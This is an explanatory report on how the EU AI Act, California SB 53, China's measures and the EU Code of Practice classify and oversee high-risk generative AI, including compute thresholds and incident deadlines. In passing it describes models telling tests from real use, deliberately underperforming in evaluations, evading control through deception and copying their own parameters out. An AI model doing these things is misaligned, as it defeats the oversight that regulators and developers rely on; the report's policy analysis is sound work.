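# Regulatory oversight of high-risk generative AI: what the rules require and how they are enforced

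## What makes generative AI high-risk, and what can a regulator do about it?

Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. Most laws that directly address it date from 2023 or later, and their heaviest duties apply only where the risk is high. Regulators worry little about a chatbot that suggests recipes, but they do worry when an employer uses the same chatbot to rank job applicants, or when the underlying technology can help someone break into a hospital's computers. Oversight covers the laws that identify such cases, the duties they place on companies, and the authorities that check compliance and punish breaches.

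### From the developer to the person affected

Every generative AI product is built on a *model*, a network that has learned patterns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. They first train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. They then refine it, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies try.

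A *system* is the product built around a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The EU AI Act, the Union's main AI law, makes the same distinction. Under *Recital 97*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act sets separate duties for models and systems, and a company that sells a product built on its own model must meet both sets. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The European Commission regards them as systems that typically contain a general-purpose model.

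The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and go into many products. The EU AI Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models as the typical example. Suppose a developer trains such a model. A software firm pays for access, adapts the model to read CVs and sells it as a recruitment tool. A supermarket chain then buys the tool and uses it to rank 5,000 job applications. The developer is the *provider* of the model and the software firm is the *provider* of the recruitment system, because each develops something and puts it on the market. The supermarket chain is the *deployer*, because it uses the system in its own work.

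Older AI had a shorter supply chain. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) observe that the builder of a single-task hiring algorithm often worked alongside the customer, so both knew what the software was for and could foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a recruitment tool has been built on it. Once a software firm has adapted the model, nobody can cleanly separate the original from the changes, so it is slow and expensive for a court to decide whose work caused the harm. Wang and colleagues still oppose releasing developers from responsibility, because developers control the core of the technology and there are only a few of them.

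### A risky use and a risky capability

Laws call AI "high-risk" for two quite different reasons, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

One reason generative AI can be high-risk is what it is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among the uses that can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. EU law calls an AI product with such a use a *high-risk system*. The Commission includes hiring because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. Even a mediocre model can seriously damage someone's career if an employer trusts it.

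The EU's AI Act has four risk levels, and high-risk systems are in the second. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps. The AI Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, added the ban on these apps. The third level covers systems that have only transparency duties, and the fourth covers everything else.

The other reason is capability, meaning what a model could do in anyone's hands. Cyberattacks are the standard example. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Biology raises a similar concern. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that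 the models would help novices make biological weapons.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition. A filter that refuses dangerous requests may fail, and it does not remove the model's underlying capability.

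The EU's counterpart is the *systemic-risk model*, a general-purpose model capable enough to cause large-scale harm. (Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" differently, for the broad social effects of AI, such as lost jobs.) American state laws use the term *frontier models* for the most capable models of their time, and identify them by the amount of computation used to train them, though it is hard to decide where to set the threshold.

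The two kinds of risk need different remedies. If the recruitment tool discriminates, the supermarket can stop using it, and the software firm can correct it. But only the underlying model's developer, or someone with power over the developer, can do anything about the model's ability to find security flaws.

### Why rules for single-purpose products fit badly

If the maker of the recruitment tool had built it the older way, with a model that only scores CVs, it could train the model on some past applications and test it on others whose outcomes are already known. It could then count the mistakes, separately for men and women if a regulator asked. A second tester with the same data should get the same numbers. According to Wang and colleagues, this kind of testing works because the target is obvious, the range of inputs is limited, and other people can reproduce the result. Requirements for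 audits and impact assessments developed around products of this sort.

A system built on a general-purpose model lacks those features. The model that ranks applicants also writes children's stories, drafts legal documents and produces code. The risks are discrimination in hiring, unsuitable material and copyright infringement in the stories, fabricated content and leaked client secrets in the legal drafts, and security holes in the code. No single test covers all of these, and a high score on a general reasoning test is weak evidence that a model avoids any of them. Even for one task, the results can change when a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) or words its instructions differently.

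New Mexico's House Bill 60, which Wang and colleagues discuss, defines AI broadly enough to include generative models but calls for disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That makes sense for a credit model with identifiable inputs such as income and debts, but very little sense for a chatbot. The EU's risk levels have a related problem because they depend on what a system is for. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, note that a system with no specific purpose is hard to classify this way.

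The Commission has tried to close that gap through intended use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This puts the burden on the company that knows the product best, but it could also classify many ordinary chatbots as high-risk.

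Wang and colleagues prefer that regulators target the uses and consequences of AI rather than its technical properties. European rules on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which alter genes at random and may carry equal or greater risks. Developers could similarly avoid a law that targets AI models by their technical properties. Wang and colleagues therefore accept such laws only where rules about use are impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and where the benefits outweigh the harms.

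The cyberattack case looks like a good candidate for that exception, because an attacker will not fill in an impact assessment and a court can act only after the damage is done. Hiring does not qualify, since an authority can inspect the employer and the tool. These examples make a reasonable case for having both kinds of rule, each for a different kind of risk.

### The tools, from weakest to strongest

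**Disclosure** is the least burdensome requirement for a company. The developer must publish information or give it to an authority. One example is a *safety framework*, the developer's written plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and most such efforts were voluntary. Outsiders can hold a company to what it discloses, but the company still decides how demanding its plan is.

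**Incident reporting** rules require a company to tell the regulator when something has gone wrong. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

**Registration** requires a company to put its product on an official list before offering it. Its effect depends on whether the authority can refuse to list the product. China's version, called *filing*, comes with a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion.

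**Testing and audit** give regulators evidence about the product itself. A test examines what a model or system does. An *audit* checks a model, system or company against a stated standard, and is independent only if the party under examination does not control the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests adding an audit duty to existing transparency laws for the companies those laws already cover. Setting the standard is difficult, because a developer with weak policies can pass if auditors can check it only against those policies. The paper also warns against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability.

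**Approval before release** keeps a product off the market until the regulator agrees. The United States regulates medical devices this way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers three routes to authorization, can recall a device afterwards, and can agree in advance which changes the maker of an AI device may later make without a fresh review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's power to correct mistakes as strong, but finds its monitoring weaker once a device is on sale, since much of it relies on manufacturers reporting their own problems.

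*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering an approval requirement for frontier models, but concedes that governments would have to do significant work first. It notes that the FDA had authorized more than 800 AI-enabled devices by May 2024. The comparison is limited because the FDA can judge a medical device against its stated purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting oversight earlier, before training. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps need permission, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biology experiments.

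**Fines, withdrawal and liability** apply after a breach or an injury, and the other tools have little force without them. A fine works if it is large enough to matter to the company. Withdrawal, which takes the product off the market, is feasible when the model runs on the developer's own computers. It fails for open-weight models because anyone can download their parameters and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall them.

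Liability lets the injured person sue, but the rejected applicant would struggle because courts generally hold a company responsible only for harm it could foresee. Wang and colleagues make the comparison with telephone makers, who are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. A directive proposed in 2022 would have made claims like the applicant's easier in the EU by letting courts order providers of high-risk systems to hand over evidence. If a provider refused, courts would have presumed it was at fault unless it could show otherwise. The EU dropped the proposal in 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recounts.

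### How the first rules came about

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The proposal treated AI largely as a product-safety matter and had no rules for general-purpose models. EU legislators added those later, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). ChatGPT's success surprised legislators, Gstrein and colleagues write, and the European Parliament's text of June 14, 2023 was the first to take full account of it. General-purpose AI then became one of the most contested subjects in the negotiations, which ended that December after a 36-hour session. The Act was published on July 12, 2024, according to European Sources Online. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and the general-purpose rules followed that August. Because the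 rules for models were added late, they form a separate set within a law that is mostly about uses.

China moved faster. Its internet regulator and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on July 10, 2023, and the measures took effect on August 15. Sun and Zeng call them the country's first binding regulation on generative AI. Zou and Zhang stress that the measures focus on services open to the public, and above all on the safety of the content those services generate. The measures may not apply at all to a company that uses generative AI only for research or for business customers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023).

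In the United States, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, which included a requirement that AI companies submit their safety tests to the government. Presidents can revoke executive orders, and Donald Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). CIO Dive reported that Trump called the testing requirement overly burdensome. By June 2026 the administration had partly changed its position, and a new order set up a system that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

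The main regimes to compare are now those of the European Union, the US federal and state governments, China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the older laws that regulators and courts have applied to AI.

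## How do the laws decide which models and uses are covered?

The European Union decides which models and uses are covered mainly by what a system is for and how much computation went into training a model. California uses both computation and the developer's revenue. China's test is whether a service can sway public opinion.

### Uses under the EU AI Act

The Act's four risk levels (prohibited, high-risk, transparency-only and minimal-risk) can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine.

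The newest of the nine prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026 and directly concerns generative AI. Under the AI Omnibus (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), a provider may not offer a system intended to produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Two equally capable generators can therefore differ in legal status because only one has working filters. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make this material.

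A system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of. The Act's *Article 6* applies if the system is a safety component of a product that EU safety laws regulate, or is itself such a product, and if those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. Some medical devices meet both conditions. The AI Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

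Most high-risk generative AI will probably fall under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, names eight areas: education, employment, essential public or private services, critical infrastructure, biometrics, policing, migration and the courts. Only particular uses within each area count. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says those in recruitment include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so the supermarket's recruitment tool is clearly covered.

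Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must intend the system for at least one of four jobs:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
- preparing material for a later assessment.

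A system that profiles people, or automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, can never use the exemption. A tool that copies details from CVs into a standard form could plausibly qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not. The European Commission says that a job-matching system does not qualify, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers.

The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market, show them to the authorities on request, and enter the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the database entry, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley. They were right, because without the entries an authority that wanted to check these exemptions would first have to find the companies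 that claimed them.

Whether a general chatbot is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its *intended purpose*, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, advertising, statements and technical documents. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count a chatbot as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Under the guidelines, if the provider has properly excluded recruitment but a supermarket uses the chatbot to rank job applicants anyway, the supermarket has changed the intended purpose and can take on the duties of a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

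The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus moved their start to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

The transparency level covers chatbots and systems that generate or manipulate content, and most of its disclosure duties began on August 2, 2026. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is minimal-risk, and the Act imposes almost no duties for it.

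### Models under the EU AI Act

The Act defines a general-purpose model in words, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical threshold. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) explains that a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video.

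That is a low bar. According to PPC Land, the guidelines' eight example models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The compute threshold for a systemic-risk model is a hundred times higher. Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The AI Omnibus did not change these rules.

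*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models.

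Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider in its own right only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than one third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is one third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10^23 FLOP, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

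### California, New York, South Korea and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A *frontier developer* has used that much compute on a model, or has started training one and intends to. A firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore seems not to count as a frontier developer.

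The heaviest duties also depend on revenue. They apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

New York's RAISE Act likewise focuses on large developers of frontier models. South Korea's AI Basic Act follows both of the EU's approaches, with a compute test for advanced models and a separate category of "high-impact" uses. China's public-opinion test applies to the service, so a popular chatbot can meet it even if the underlying model is small, while a much larger model that a company uses only for internal research may fall outside it.

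### Working out a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A *token* is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations per parameter.

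A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 400 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Other models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones enter the formula. For a model with 30 billion active parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Our World in Data puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI.

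| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU systemic-risk line (10^25) | California frontier line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 30 billion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The formula covers only the main training run, but the EU counts cumulative compute. The 30-billion-parameter model would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer used another 3 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning.

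The one-third rule is generous. By the same formula, a software firm that fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of recruitment data uses about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. One third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, five thousand times as much.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a company can know a model will exceed it before anyone can test what the model does. The Act's *Recital 112* notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute in advance. Knowing this early gives the regulator a chance to prepare that testing a finished model cannot. Counting operations also leaves less room for argument than judging whether a model is dangerous.

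Outsiders, however, often cannot calculate a model's total compute. Our World in Data reports that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. When a developer discloses nothing, researchers estimate the total from the developer's hardware and how it was used, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. A regulator with access to the company's records can determine the total more accurately, but it has to know which company to ask.

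The more serious objection is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year, because of better algorithms and reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, describes a comparison that Anthropic published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 reportedly have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but o1 scores 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. The EU and California partly address the objection by counting the operations used in reinforcement learning, but they count every operation equally, however much capability it adds.

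*Distillation* creates a different gap. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and pass on much of the large model's ability. California's definition lists the compute for the original training run and later modifications, but does not mention the compute used to train the large model, so the small model can fall below the threshold even if the large one was far above it.

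Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. Processing that many tokens with the 30-billion-parameter model above would take roughly 1.8 × 10^18 operations, about one four-millionth of its training compute. An attacker could easily afford that, and it would not count toward any training threshold.

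### Anthropic's figures and the 10^26 line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models "used considerably less" and notes that the totals include reinforcement learning.

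California includes it as well, so the comparison is fair. Most Claude models of 2026 are not frontier models under SB 53.

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. (A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above it.) But SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new model and notify the state of serious incidents only for frontier models. Neither duty would apply to a Claude model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, however capable it was. A rival that trained only models of that size would not be a frontier developer at all, even if it led the world. McCandlish said that reliance on the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

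The EU is in a better position because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is at nine times its threshold, and the Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below it. But this power is useful only if the Commission finds out what the model can do.

### What could replace or supplement the threshold?

The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. The change would bring many of the missing Claude models back under the law, but perhaps not for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of that decline. Each cut also brings in more models that are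 well behind the frontier.

Capability tests would measure the danger more directly, and the EU's definition already allows for them. But evaluators can run them only once there is a model to test, and AISI's experiment shows that the result can depend on how many tokens they are willing to pay for. A developer that wanted to avoid being covered by the law would therefore have a reason to spend less on testing.

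Companies are also looking for better measures to use themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning and that developers can change the figure by training or evaluating differently. He also warned that a limit based on loss could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. These proposals are for voluntary restraint, and a legislature that borrowed the measures would need to define them much more tightly.

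Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. California's revenue test does this only in part, because it applies only to developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A law could drop that condition and cover every advanced model from a company above a certain size. It would then not matter whether a Claude model used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations. However, revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell might have none.

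A spending threshold would cover that laboratory. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Any plausible spending threshold would cover a company of that size. But running a popular chatbot can be expensive even if its owner trains nothing new, so the law would have to separate spending on research and training from spending on serving customers. An efficient newcomer could also produce a dangerous model while spending too little to be covered. The most defensible design probably combines compute as an early warning, a company-level test for the largest developers, and a power to add models that testing shows to be dangerous.

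Of the two existing thresholds, the EU's is easier to change. The Commission can amend it by *delegated act*, a decision that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. California's threshold is part of a statute, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment to change it. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the threshold, taking into account how early a developer can know that it qualifies and whether outsiders can verify this.

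## What must developers of general-purpose models do in the European Union?

Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Act states these duties briefly, and most of the practical detail is in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025.

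### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 of the Act requires each provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider does not have to publish this documentation, but must hand it over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code includes a standard form for it.

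The provider must also give the companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. The software firm with the recruitment tool depends on this information because it cannot see how the developer trained the model. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum that providers must supply, starting with a general description of the model. Providers may still protect their trade secrets, so the two sides can easily disagree about how much information is enough. On a help page, OpenAI directs customers to compliance information and reminds them that they are responsible for their own legal obligations.

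The copyright duty concerns the material that developers collect for training. EU law generally lets a company copy works for text and data mining if it can lawfully access them and the rightsholder has not reserved that right. A provider needs a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. The Code adds further commitments, which the law firm BCLP describes in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. When they crawl the web, signatories agree to collect only works they can lawfully access and to obey notices that reserve rights. They also agree to take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from producing infringing material, to forbid infringing uses in their terms, and to give copyright holders a contact point and a way to complain.

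Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* explains the template. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary describes public and private datasets, lists all the large publicly available ones, and details how the provider removed illegal content. A newspaper can use the summary to judge whether a provider respected the conditions for data mining. But the summary describes datasets rather than individual works, so a novelist may not learn whether the provider used a particular book.

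A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

These duties also apply to a company that uses its model only in its own chatbot. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and offers or uses that system. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to systemic-risk models.

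### Open-source models and older models

Article 53 of the Act partially exempts open-source developers. They can skip the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. It must also release the model under a free and open-source license that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it, so a model that anyone can download but not modify does not qualify.

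The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. This is sensible because a regulator cannot withdraw an open model after its release, so it has a strong reason to want the evaluation results early.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but for models released before then, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Leading developers now replace their models so often that the extension probably matters most for older models that other companies have built into their products.

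### What Article 55 adds for systemic-risk models

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must also track, document and report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model against cyberattacks.

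Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how many days a company has to report an incident. The Code's safety and security chapter addresses both in ten commitments. When the chapter appeared, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

### How one model goes through the Code

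Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model that will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It notifies the Commission on February 1, 2027 and plans to release the model on June 1.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must complete a safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, which here means by March 1. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework covers how the company will assess each risk, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as the risk rises, and who is responsible for this work. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

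During training, the company runs light evaluations, such as automated tests, at points it has chosen in advance. It might run one after using a certain amount of compute, or before giving more people access. It must complete a full assessment before release.

**Identifying the risks.** The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model could help someone carry out an attack or cause an accident, for instance by making a weapon easier to design or obtain.
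- *Cyber offense*: the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- *Loss of control*: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Harmful manipulation*: someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. Bias in one recruitment tool would not normally meet that test, because much weaker models can also be biased.

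**Analyzing them.** For cyber offense, the company might develop a scenario in which a criminal group uses the model to break into hospital computer systems. It then tests whether the model could do this. Its testers must be able to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, for example by giving it suitable tools and enough computation. As AISI's simulated cyberattack showed, testers who allow too few tokens can miss the danger. The company must also use methods that reduce the chance of a model deliberately underperforming during tests. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and generally requires outside evaluators to take part. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical."

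**Deciding what is acceptable.** For each of the four named risks, the company must define *risk tiers*, or levels of danger based on what the model can do. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why its approach is adequate. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests miss something, the model improves later or users get around the safeguards.

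If the risk is too high, the company must not proceed. It can hold back the model, limit access to it or add safeguards, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. It must then repeat the assessment.

**Securing the model.** A thief who copies the model's parameters can remove its safeguards, so the Code sets a minimum standard for security. The company must plan for an outside group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also plan for insider threats, including the model copying its own parameters to an outside system, and for any other attackers it expects. For a leading laboratory, those should presumably include foreign intelligence services. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

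**Reporting to the AI Office.** The company must send the AI Office a *model report* by the time the model goes on the market. Under the Code, the company must justify in detail why it accepts the risks and give the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

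The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the company releases the model. In the example, the report could arrive on June 1, the day the public gets access. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, as long as the company promptly sends an interim version with its main reasons for going ahead. The rule therefore requires extensive disclosure, but it is much weaker than the approval that American regulators require for medical devices.

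The public sees less than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries of the framework and the model report only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

### After the release

The company must monitor the model and update its report if the original justification no longer looks sound. Possible reasons include a serious incident, further training, access to new tools, or better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the earlier results. If a planned upgrade undermines the justification, the Code requires the company to complete a new full assessment and update the report before releasing the upgrade.

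For its most capable models, the company must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. The company must also review the framework at least every 12 months, checking whether it is still adequate and whether the company has followed it.

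The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
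| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

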